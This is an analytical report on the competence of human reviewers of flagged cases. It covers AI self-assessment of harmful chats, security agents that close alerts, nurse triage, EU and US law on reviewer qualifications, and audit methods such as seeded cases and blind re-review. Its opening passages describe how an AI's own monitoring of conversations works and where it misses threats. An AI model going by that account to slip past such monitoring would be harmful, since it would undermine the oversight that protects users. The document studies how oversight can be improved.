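On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It also flagged 1% of the conversations that the classifier had rated harmless. These figures measure agreement with another AI, so the share of harmful conversations that self-assessment catches could be lower. For example, if the classifier caught only 90% of high-priority conversations, self-assessment would catch about 85% of them (94% of 90%), plus any it flagged that the classifier had missed.

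Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system from 凤凰网, gives one example in which a single business customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse.

According to 凤凰网, the system groups its flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team. This is a good way to find a fraud ring, whose separate conversations may look harmless. It is less suitable for the Polish case, because a few hours could matter and a user might make only one clear threat. However, self-assessment is only one layer of Anthropic's monitoring, and another layer could flag the threat sooner.

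According to the same report, Claude learned to make these assessments by imitating a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Part of Claude's training score depended on how closely its priorities matched those of Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview doesn't recognise a certain kind of threat, Claude probably won't either.

### AI agents that close security alerts

A priority score leaves the decision to a person, but some AI agents also decide whether a person needs to see the case. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested agents as first-tier security analysts. They replayed four days of recorded network activity that included an attack, and gave the agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack. For each alert, the agent could search the surrounding records before closing it or passing it to a human analyst.

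Five common designs missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. One reason was that the agents treated an empty search result as a sign of safety, though it may only mean that they searched in the wrong place. When searches for surrounding activity found nothing, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts.

Agents made more errors when asked to check their own work. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions on review but changed 79 right ones to wrong. Another corrected 25 and introduced 132 new errors. The agents often reinterpreted the evidence they already had instead of looking for more.

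Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that separates these jobs. A group of agents gathers evidence and proposes a decision, one agent challenges it without seeing the group's reasoning, and another acts as judge. The judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, because nobody may look at a closed alert again. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the five common designs.

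The improvement is large, but the sample makes it hard to tell how well the system would do elsewhere. Two detection rules, both about failed requests to a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Nobody could have known that in advance, and on another network the same rules might mostly flag harmless mistakes.

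Only two alerts came from the attack's most serious step, in which the intruder gained extra privileges on a computer. The new system missed seven alerts in total, so it could have missed both of these and still got the same score. Tsegai and colleagues also designed the system after studying how the other agents failed on the same alerts, which may have made the test easier for it.

### Experienced nurses as a filter

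People can do the sorting too. At Nottingham University Hospitals in England, a team of experienced nurses monitors every patient's vital signs on evenings, nights and weekends. They see alerts from NEWS-2, the current version of the National Early Warning Score, and decide which patients an on-call doctor should review urgently. A score of five or more normally calls for such a review. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) followed 765 hospital stays by respiratory patients over six months.

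Out of hours, staff recorded 8,971 scores of five or more, and only 586 of them (6.5%) led to an urgent review. If every high score had led to one, the doctors would have had about 15 times as many to do. The same patient could have a high score many times in one night, and some already had a treatment plan, so staff did not necessarily ignore 93.5% of the patients who were getting worse.

The nurses also sent doctors to patients whom the score would have missed. Of the 687 urgent reviews, 101 (14.7%) followed a score below five. A filter that can only remove alerts could not have found these patients. To catch what the software misses, someone who sorts flagged conversations at an AI company would also need access to conversations that weren't flagged.

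Staff seem to have used information that the score leaves out. NEWS-2 adds the same two points whether a patient is receiving a little extra oxygen or a lot. Among patients on the most oxygen, 16% of readings led to a review when the amount had just gone up, compared with 4.7% when it was stable.

The reviews changed the patient's treatment 58% of the time overall, but only 38% when the score was exactly five. Gonem and colleagues suggest that staff often requested these borderline reviews because of the protocol rather than because they were worried. If so, the nurses' judgment was a better guide than the threshold in these cases.

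It is harder to tell whether the nurses failed to escalate patients who needed a doctor. Staff tended to pick out the sickest, since 24.4% of the patients who had an urgent review died in hospital, compared with 7.3% of those who did not have one. However, about 32 patients died without an urgent review. Some of them may have been beyond treatment, and Gonem and colleagues leave open whether an urgent review could have saved any of the rest.

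### A case that no expert sees

Suppose a Polish-speaking threat specialist is on duty and available when the Polish conversation arrives. Any sensible assignment rule would choose this person. But the sorting software misclassifies the crucial sentence as an idiom and gives the conversation a priority of two out of ten, and reviewers only have time for cases that score five or more. The specialist never sees the conversation, so the outcome is the same whether their error rate is 5% or 30%.

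Giving the case a low priority was a more serious mistake than sending it to the wrong reviewer would have been. An English-speaking reviewer who opened it might have noticed that it was in Polish and passed it on. A low priority leaves nobody in a position to notice, just as the experts in tier 2 never see an attack that tier 1 closes.

The software won't learn from this mistake either. Like the system that Saketos and colleagues describe, it gets feedback only on cases that a person reviews. If it underrates Polish threats, reviewers will see few of them, and their decisions will provide little evidence of the error.

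Different sorting methods can overlook very different cases. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, compared three methods on 74,909 real security alerts that analysts had already judged. They grouped similar alerts into 503 clusters, and each method selected the 32 it ranked most worth escalating. At most 4.1% of the alerts in each selection were harmless, so all three methods would have looked good to a manager who checked only for false alarms. Yet two of the three pairs of methods had almost no clusters in common, and the third pair shared only about five.

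The analysts' judgments may not have been independent of the sorting. The category that the monitoring software had given an alert predicted the analyst's verdict almost perfectly, scoring 0.995 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The categories may be very good, analysts may have tended to accept them, or the software's makers may have based them on earlier verdicts. Ghifiardi and Rachman recommend auditing for that last possibility before any company relies on such a system.

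A company could run two sorters and send a case to a reviewer if either one flags it. Reviewers would have more false alarms to read, but the sorters would miss fewer dangerous cases, provided they made different mistakes. A model that learned its priorities from another would therefore be a poor backup for it.

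## What does the law require of reviewers?

Few laws specify who must review an escalated case. Those that do mostly use general words such as "competent" and leave the company to interpret them. US health insurance has the most specific rules, which link the reviewer's field of medicine to the treatment in dispute.

Most of these rules protect the person a decision is about. In the Polish case, they might help the man contest his ban, but they would do little for the supervisor if a reviewer wrongly closed the case.

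### Competence and authority under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. An organisation that uses such a system is its *deployer*. *Article 26* of the Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

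The Act doesn't define "necessary", and it sets no review time or hours of coverage. "Support" could include enough colleagues and time per case, but the same article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. It is unclear whether a company breaks the rule at weekends if its only Polish-speaking reviewer works only on weekdays.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who is senior, but not who can read Polish or is on duty on Saturday.

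The European Commission's *Article 14* covers the system's design. The developer must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness may not be enough, since the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment still misjudged most images when the supposed AI was wrong. Neither article requires a test of whether overseers notice such errors.

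These duties probably don't cover the Polish case. The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing, and a chat company's own search for threats doesn't clearly fall under any of them.

### Two people for a face match

The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as using facial recognition to pick someone out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

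A second reviewer who copies the first adds no protection. The word "separately" suggests that a countersignature isn't enough, but the article doesn't specify whether the second reviewer may know the first one's answer.

The rule also has a large exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which applies if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception removes the second reviewer from some of the cases where a mistake does most harm.

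For the same biometric systems, the European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that identify the people who verified each result. Other high-risk systems must also keep logs, but those don't have to name the reviewers. The biometric logs don't have to show how long the reviewers spent on each result or what training they had.

Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. In the Tumbler Ridge case, about eight months passed between the employees' debate and the attack. A company that kept its records for only the minimum period could have deleted them by then.

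### The 2026 postponement

None of these three articles applies yet. The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI. This law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), delays those duties until 2 December 2027. It also delays the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028.

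A system already in use before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that installs a recruitment tool in November 2027 and never redesigns it could therefore avoid the duty to appoint competent overseers for as long as it uses the tool. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The law did not change the wording of the three articles, but it weakened a duty that already applied. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. Under the new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must support their staff's learning but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

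The delay is partly due to late technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

The European Commission must write guidelines on Article 26, and these could explain what competence a reviewer needs. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and leave deployers' duties to a later document.

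### Complaints to online platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, users can complain to a platform that removes their post or suspends their account. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not by automated means alone. The Act has applied to the first group of very large online platforms since August 2023, and to most online platforms since February 2024.

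"Under the supervision of" is weaker than "by", since one qualified manager in charge of a room of untrained reviewers might satisfy it. Article 20, in the copy published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, also requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely and diligent way, but sets no deadline in hours or days.

The Commission designates platforms as very large on the basis that 10% of the EU's population visit them every month (Peers, 2026). These platforms must also publish the number of moderators they have for each official EU language, along with the moderators' qualifications, language skills and training. They must report this at least every six months, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. In *Human Resource Management in Social Media Content Moderation*, Núñez-Cansado and Quintana Gómez found that the reports show large differences between languages.

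The reports must also include accuracy indicators for automated moderation, broken down by language. The Act does not require the same for human moderators, so a report may show how many Polish-speaking moderators a platform has without showing how often they are right.

It is also doubtful whether these rules cover a private chat with an AI, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores users' content and makes it available to the public.

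### When does a person's involvement count?

Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. A company can avoid the restriction by adding a person to the decision process, so regulators had to define what that person must do.

The European data protection authorities said in guidelines they revised in February 2018 that human involvement in a decision must be more than a "token gesture". They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office gives similar guidance and adds that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the software's recommendation instead of applying it routinely. UK law has used the test of "meaningful human involvement" since February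 2026.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided that Uber had failed a test of this kind. The company had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and it argued that employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber's failure to make clear what qualifications and knowledge these employees had counted against it.

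In December 2023, the EU's highest court made the rules on automated decisions even harder to avoid. It ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating an automated credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender makes the final choice.

California's privacy regulator has written a more detailed test, which businesses must meet from 1 January 2027. It covers significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. A human reviewer counts only if they know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. But a reviewer can know what a risk score means without knowing the subject. For example, they could understand the score on the Polish conversation and still misread the idiom.

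The law firm DLA Piper argues that the AI Act and data protection law increasingly expect the same things of human oversight. But adding a reviewer has different legal effects under each. Under the GDPR and the California rules, a decision can be exempt from the restrictions on automated decisions if a reviewer is sufficiently involved. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the draft guidelines, a high-risk system remains high-risk under the AI Act however much people are involved. A company therefore can't avoid the Act's other duties by adding a reviewer.

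### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by the US health insurer Cigna. For each treatment, the software checked the patient's diagnosis against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, a company doctor signed the refusal, usually without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, doctors refused more than 300,000 payment claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

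All those reviews together would have taken about 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. The doctors had medical qualifications and the authority to approve a claim, but they lacked time with each case.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx sped up payment for routine claims, used simple sorting technology rather than AI, and was used only after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. The last point matters, but a patient could still receive an unexpected bill. Whether the software counts as AI makes little difference to whether a doctor reviewed the claim.

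Some of the refusals may have been correct, since a doctor may have little to judge if a policy never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis. But then the doctor's signature adds no safeguard. Appeals were unlikely to correct many mistakes either, since Cigna estimated in a document that only about 5% of patients would appeal refusals of one such test.

A committee of the US House of Representatives asked Cigna for documents in May 2023. Patients sued in California that July, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed part of their case to continue.

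### Health insurers must match the reviewer to the case

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that the US government pays to cover people over 65 and some disabled people. Before such a plan refuses a service as medically unnecessary, a doctor or other health professional must review the request. Since January 2024, the reviewer has needed expertise in a field appropriate to the service, rather than just "sufficient medical and other expertise". The reviewer doesn't need the same specialty as the patient's own doctor, but a plan could hardly justify having an eye specialist refuse a hip operation. If the patient appeals on medical grounds, a doctor with suitable expertise who took no part in the first decision must review the case.

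California already allowed only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, to decide that a treatment is medically unnecessary. SB 1120, which has applied since January 2025, added that software may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. State law also requires the insurer to give the treating doctor the name and telephone number of the person responsible for a refusal. However, California generally can't impose these rules on health plans that employers fund themselves.

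Both sets of rules require the expert only for a refusal, because a refusal is what harms the patient. In a queue of possible threats, closing a case can be the more harmful decision. An equivalent rule would allow only someone who reads Polish to close the Polish conversation. This would be expensive, since most flagged conversations are harmless and the company would need a qualified reader to close each one.

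### The rules compared

| Rule | Applies from | Expertise | Authority | Time to review | Record of who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | "Necessary" competence and training | "Necessary" authority, with the ability to override | No minimum | Logs, but no reviewer's name required |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | December 2027 | The same, for at least two people | The same | No minimum | Names of those who verified the match |
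| Digital Services Act, complaints | February 2024; August 2023 for the first very large platforms | Appropriately qualified supervisors | Platform must reverse wrong decisions | "Timely", but no minimum | No name required |
| EU and UK data protection | May 2018; new UK wording since February 2026 | Competence to change the decision (guidance) | Power to change the decision (guidance) | No minimum, but must consider the relevant data (guidance) | No name required |
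| California automated decisions | January 2027 | Can interpret the output | Power to change the decision | No minimum, but must analyse the relevant information | No name required |
| Medicare Advantage refusals | January 2024 | Field appropriate to the service | Must review before the plan refuses | No minimum | Not part of the expertise rule |
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Competent in the specific clinical issues | Only a qualified professional may refuse | No minimum, but must consider the patient's history | Name and telephone number for the treating doctor |

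The laws are weakest on time. Several limit how long a person may wait for an answer, but none sets a minimum time for the reviewer to spend on the case. Since January 2026, for instance, Medicare Advantage plans have had to answer most standard requests within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours. A plan with too few reviewers can meet these deadlines by having them read less.

A fixed minimum review time would be a crude remedy, because some cases need only ten seconds. Requiring companies to record review times and explain very short ones would be more useful.

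### Few rules have been put to the test

Data protection law has the clearest record, because the outcome of the Uber case depended on what the reviewers did and knew. Companies don't have to comply yet with the AI Act's oversight duties or California's rules on automated decisions, so these can't have led to penalties.

In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, over misleading account verification, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not reviewers' qualifications. In October 2025, it had reached a preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard for users to explain their appeals or submit evidence. That view is more relevant to reviewers' work, because even a qualified reviewer can make a bad decision without the facts.

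It is unclear whether any insurer has paid a penalty for using a reviewer from the wrong field. The lawsuit against Cigna concerns how the company reviewed claims before SB 1120 took effect.

### Can a duty to have reviewers make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared what 41 policies expected of people with research on how people use algorithms. People often fail to notice an algorithm's mistakes, and when they override it, they may replace a good recommendation with a bad one. Green argued that policies that rely on human oversight therefore offer less protection than promised.

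Green then argues that the promise of human review does harm. An agency can use the presence of a reviewer to justify software that would otherwise be too unreliable or controversial to adopt. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the reviewer rather than the people who chose the software. Green wrote about governments, but the Cigna case shows how the same could happen in a company, since a doctor's signature can make an automated refusal look like a medical judgment.

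One reply is that oversight works better in some settings than others. The experienced nurses in Nottingham, for example, found patients whom the warning score alone would have missed. That is a reason to require better reviewers, more time and better information before giving up on human review. Green could answer that most laws don't require these in any detail, and the table largely supports him.

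Defenders of the AI Act can also point to its other requirements for developers, including on data and accuracy. Article 14 presents oversight as particularly important for the risks that remain despite them. This answers part of Green's objection, as long as regulators enforce the other requirements and don't accept a named overseer as a substitute.

A third reply is that even a weak duty gives people grounds to sue. Uber's drivers won because the law entitled them to more than a symbolic review. But they started their case in 2020 and didn't get the appeal judgment until 2023, which is a long time to wait for someone who has lost their income.

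Green's criticism is strongest against rules that let a company avoid other restrictions by adding a human reviewer, because the company then has a reason to hire the cheapest reviewer who meets the requirement. It is weaker against the Medicare Advantage rule, which requires the reviewer to know the relevant field and doesn't exempt the insurer from other rules.

He proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its form of oversight works, then submit both to public review before it goes ahead. The law could require this and still require reviewers. But the evidence is hard to gather for rare kinds of case. With ten Polish-language threat cases a week, a company could collect the 20 or so decisions needed to expose a very poor reviewer in two weeks, if it could establish the right answers. Collecting the 2,000 or so needed to distinguish two reviewers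 with similar error rates would take nearly four years. A regulator could reasonably expect the company to rule out a very poor reviewer before launch, but not to prove that it had chosen the better of two good ones.

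## How can an audit show whether the reviewers were competent?

A company can't rule out even a very poor reviewer unless it knows who decided each case and how many of those decisions were right. An auditor can reconstruct what happened to each case, then count how often cases reached someone with the right skills, and finally check a sample of the decisions.

### Rebuild the record

For the Polish case, a useful record might look like this:

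| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the case needed | Polish, and experience of judging threats |
| Who decided it | Reviewer 14, first tier |
| Tested skills | Threats in English: passed in March. Polish: never tested |
| Shift | Thursday, 09:00 to 17:00; a Polish speaker was also on duty |
| Time spent | 40 seconds |
| Material opened | Machine translation of the last ten messages |
| Authority | Could ban the account but not call the police |
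| Outcome | Closed as harmless |
| Changes of routing | None; the label was "violence", with no language |

Someone who doesn't know who reviewed the case should fill in the first row. Otherwise, the person filling it in may be tempted to decide that the case needed whatever skills the reviewer had.

An audit should count only the skills a reviewer had shown in a test by the day of the decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a template for describing oversight staff, including their competencies and responsibilities. Its worked example lists what each person "is trained in", which is weaker evidence than a test result.

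If a manager overruled the reviewer, the record needs to show both the reviewer's recommendation and the final action. A reviewer who wanted to call the police but lacked the authority may have judged the case correctly, even if the final action was wrong.

Auditors have to get most of this information from software logs, and the law often doesn't require logs as detailed as an audit needs. To test how much such logs can reveal, Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, traced 799 alerts about older patients' medicines that software had sent to 75 primary care clinicians in Massachusetts. The logs showed who opened each alert, when they opened it, to the second, and what they looked at next. The intended clinician opened 78.5% of the alerts, and a colleague or another member of staff opened the rest.

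The log codes were hard to interpret, so the researchers created fictional patients, triggered alerts for them and had a doctor open the alerts. A data manager could then see which codes each action produced. An auditor could do the same with a dummy case.

The researchers also found it hard to work out how full an inbox had been when an alert arrived. They had to collect a year of earlier messages and remove those the clinician had already dealt with. A company that will later want to know how long its queue was on a given night should record the length that night, along with the list of reviewers on duty.

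The record should also include work done elsewhere, because a contractor who reviews chats for two companies could be exhausted without either company knowing. *Standard; Cytotechnologist responsibilities* (2010), a rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires technicians who examine cell samples to document how many slides they read in each 24 hours, including slides read at other laboratories.

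### Measure the match rate

The *match rate* is the share of cases that someone with the necessary skills decided:

match rate = cases decided by a qualified reviewer ÷ all cases that needed a decision

The denominator of the match rate should include cases that nobody opened. Otherwise, a company could raise the rate by ignoring every case it had no specialist for.

Suppose 970 English and 30 Polish cases arrive in a month, and qualified reviewers decide 960 of the English ones. One reviewer speaks Polish and works 45 of the week's 168 hours. Polish cases that arrive at other times go to whoever is free, so the Polish speaker decides about eight of the 30. The match rate is 97% overall but only 27% for Polish.

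Splitting the Polish match rate by hour helps explain it. If the rate is near 100% on weekday afternoons and zero at night, the company has a coverage problem. If it is 27% even while the Polish speaker is on duty, the routing is probably at fault, and hiring a second speaker would help much less than recording each case's language.

The auditor can't split the data by language, subject and time of day at once, because ten languages, eight subjects and four times of day make 320 combinations, with about three cases in each. It is better to look at each variable separately, and then combine them where the match rate is worst.

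Some cases reach the wrong person first and the right one later, so the auditor should calculate separate match rates for the first reviewer and the person who made the final decision. A large difference would mean that reviewers are correcting the software's routing by hand, which takes time and works only if the first reviewer notices the problem.

### Test reviewers with seeded cases

Qualifications alone don't show whether a reviewer decided correctly, so the auditor also has to check the decisions. One way is to test reviewers by placing *seeded cases*, which have a known right answer, in the queue.

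Many airports test their X-ray screeners with software called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's belongings. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain that at many European airports, a screener who finds too few of these images must take extra training and pass a test before returning to work.

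The test images have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images from an airport where screeners had found 88% of the projected threats. The raters judged 34% of the images unrealistic in some way. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others it was somewhere no terrorist would hide it. If screeners at the airport had recognised all the unrealistic images as tests and found the threat in every one, they would have found only 82% of the threats in the realistic images. The study didn't measure how often screeners recognised a test while working, so 82% is the lowest figure consistent with the ratings.

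Threats that the software projected onto loose items in a tray looked unrealistic 65% of the time, compared with 8% for threats in bags. A seeded threat written in textbook Polish and sent from an account created that morning might also look unrealistic.

Seeding also makes dangerous cases more common, and screeners miss fewer threats when threats are more common. Airports want this effect because it keeps screeners alert. But the hit rate an auditor measures during a month of heavy seeding may fall once the seeding stops.

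The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, tests its whole process with invented cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality team creates cases with false names, real street addresses and plausible crimes. For example, the team puts blood with a known alcohol content into the police's usual kits and sends it in through the police property room. From 2015 to 2018 the team submitted 973 cases, of which analysts completed 901. Analysts recognized 51 of the submitted cases as tests, though that count may not include cases where an analyst was suspicious but said nothing.

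A chat company could similarly send invented conversations through its monitoring software instead of giving them directly to a reviewer. This would show whether the software flags them, labels them correctly and sends them to the right person. The company would have to intercept any referral before it reached the police. Houston took a comparable precaution by limiting its fingerprint tests to property and non-violent crimes, so that analysts would search only a local database.

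Secrecy matters because people can behave differently when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on hidden tests than on declared ones. A company can tell reviewers that it uses seeded cases without telling them which cases are seeded. It can also compare how long reviewers spend on seeded cases with how long they spend on similar ordinary ones. If they spend twice as long on the seeded cases, they have probably learned to spot them.

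### Ask a second reviewer who doesn't know the first answer

Seeded cases test reviewers on problems the auditor thought of. *Blind re-review*, in which a second person decides a real case without knowing the first decision, can reveal problems nobody expected.

Radiology has a long-running programme of second readings called RADPEER. A second doctor rereads a random sample of scans and usually disagrees with the first in fewer than 10% of them, according to *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations*. However, the second doctor can see the first reading. A doctor checking their manager's work might hesitate to disagree, so the true rate of disagreement could be higher.

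Breast cancer screening provides some evidence that blinding matters. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* describes a study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues of a programme in which two people read each mammogram. The programme detected 83.1% of cancers when the second reader didn't know the first reader's decision, and 75.5% when the second reader knew it. Unnecessary referrals were also higher with blinding, at 2.6% of women screened compared with 2.2%. The programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, so blinding might have less effect where a third reader settles disagreements.

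The second reviewer also needs the right expertise. An audit should send cases in Polish to a Polish speaker for re-review, especially if the first reviewer didn't speak it.

Disagreements vary in importance. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* reports three studies of CT scans of injured patients in which readings differed in 26–37% of cases. In one, the second reading changed the patient's care in only 2.3%. An auditor of conversations could separately count the disagreements that would have changed what the company did.

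Blind re-review takes a lot of expert time. Rereading just 5% of five types of scan would occupy a radiologist for more than 60 hours a year. Following every patient until the diagnosis became clear would take even more time. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* explains that this is why radiology came to accept agreement between doctors as a substitute for knowing who was right.

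### Look at appeals and what happened later

Appeals take little work for the auditor because the affected person finds the suspect case. But few people appeal. US health insurers issued more than 49 million refusals in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, according to PBS. Even if every appeal had succeeded, an auditor would have learned nothing from them about the other 99.8% of refusals.

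The first appeal may also repeat the mistake. ProPublica reported that Cigna refused to pay for a patient's vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency, which was what the test was meant to find. An outside doctor overturned it seven months after the test. An audit that relied only on Cigna's own appeal decision would have counted the refusal as correct.

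Later events are sometimes the best evidence. Chan and colleagues could identify missed pneumonia because many patients came back within ten days. After closing a user's case, a chat company might learn that the user had returned with a more explicit threat, or that the police had found a weapon.

But the company's action can change the outcome. If a police visit prevents an attack, the user harms nobody and the referral may look like a false alarm. The company also hears more about the users it reported than about those it ignored. And a reasonable decision can have a terrible outcome, so someone who doesn't know the outcome should judge whether the reviewer decided well on the information available.

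### Check the cases that reviewers closed

Auditors may be drawn to escalated cases, which are fewer and have more paperwork. But they will never find a missed threat there.

Suppose reviewers escalate 100 flagged conversations, of which 60 are dangerous, and close another 900. If the auditor checks only the escalated cases, the reviewers appear to have made 40 mistakes, all false alarms. Now suppose the auditor also has experts reread all 100 cases closed by reviewers without the necessary skills, and a random 80 of the other 800 closed cases. The experts find ten missed threats among the 100 and one among the 80.

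Each of the 80 cases represents ten, so the second group has an estimated ten missed threats, which brings the estimated total to 20. Reviewers therefore caught about 60 of 80 dangerous conversations, or 75%. Half of the estimated 20 comes from a single case, so the true number could be quite different. But leaving out the weights would be a bigger mistake, because the experts found 11 missed threats in 180 cases, or 6%, while the estimate for all the closed cases is only about 2%.

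US medical laboratories already have to re-examine at least 10% of the cervical smears and similar samples that their staff have read as normal. New York's Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program (2016) proposed choosing these samples at random while including some from patients at higher risk of cancer. It also proposed counting the re-examined samples towards the daily limit of the person rereading them, which would discourage laboratories from adding audits to an already full day.

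Random sampling works much less well for conversations the software never flagged. With the classifier described at the beginning, about 990,000 of every million conversations go unflagged, and only one of those is dangerous. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would have about a 1% chance of including it. Seeded cases that start as ordinary conversations are a more practical way to test the software.

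### An average can hide the problem

Suppose that an audit checks 500 decisions and finds these errors:

| | Cases | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched reviewer | 400 | 24 | 6% |
| Mismatched reviewer | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| All | 500 | 42 | 8.4% |

Mismatched reviewers decided a fifth of the cases but made 43% of the errors. If they had been wrong only 6% of the time, there would have been 12 fewer errors. A manager who sees only the overall error rate of 8.4% might conclude that the reviewers are fairly good.

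This doesn't prove that the mismatch caused those 12 errors, because the mismatched cases may have been harder. Suppose that every reviewer, matched or not, gets 2% of easy cases and 22% of hard cases wrong. If 80 of the 400 matched cases and 80 of the 100 mismatched cases are hard, the expected error rates are 6% and 18%, even though better matching would prevent no errors.

If the software sends the hardest cases to specialists instead, the benefit of matching will look too small.

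Comparing cases of similar difficulty helps, but the auditor may not be able to judge difficulty well. Randomly assigning cases to reviewers deals with this problem better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 6% and 18%, the auditor would need about 115 cases for each kind of reviewer. But randomly assigning live threats would be reckless, because a Polish conversation could go to someone who can't read Polish. A company could limit the experiment to low-risk cases such as spam, or have a qualified reviewer check every decision before it takes effect.

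A safer method is to have both kinds of reviewer judge the same old cases. Suppose they each judge 200, with these results:

| | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both right | 158 |
| Only the matched reviewer right | 30 |
| Only the mismatched reviewer right | 6 |
| Both wrong | 6 |

The error rates are again 6% and 18%, but this time the cases are identical. The 36 cases that only one reviewer got right are the evidence for which reviewer is better. If the two were equally good, a split as uneven as 30 to 6 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 such tests. Both reviewers should get the information and time they would have on a normal shift, since a mismatched reviewer given an extra hour could look up the idiom.

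With more than one reviewer of each kind, the auditor should also check that the gap doesn't come from one unusually weak reviewer. From two hundred cases, we can learn a lot about a pair of reviewers but much less about Polish speakers in general.

### How many cases are enough?

The number depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a random sample from a large queue:

cases needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

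Here p is the error rate the auditor expects, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence, which means that about 95 in 100 such samples would give an estimate within the margin. For an error rate of about 10%:

| Margin | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 138 |
| 3 percentage points | 384 |
| 1 percentage point | 3,457 |

The auditor needs 384 cases from each group they want to assess separately. A sample of 384 from the whole queue might contain only a dozen Polish cases. At ten Polish threats a week, the company would need about nine months to collect 384. If it only wants to know how well reviewers did on last year's 520 Polish cases, a sample of about 221 is enough, because that is a large part of the total.

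A perfect score can also mislead. Suppose an auditor checks 300 random decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. In a queue that closes 100,000 cases a year, that still allows for nearly 1,000 mistakes. At the same confidence level, a reviewer who gets all of 20 seeded cases right could have a true error rate of up to about 14%.

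### When the experts disagree

All these figures assume that the auditor knows the right answer, but qualified experts can disagree about an ambiguous threat.

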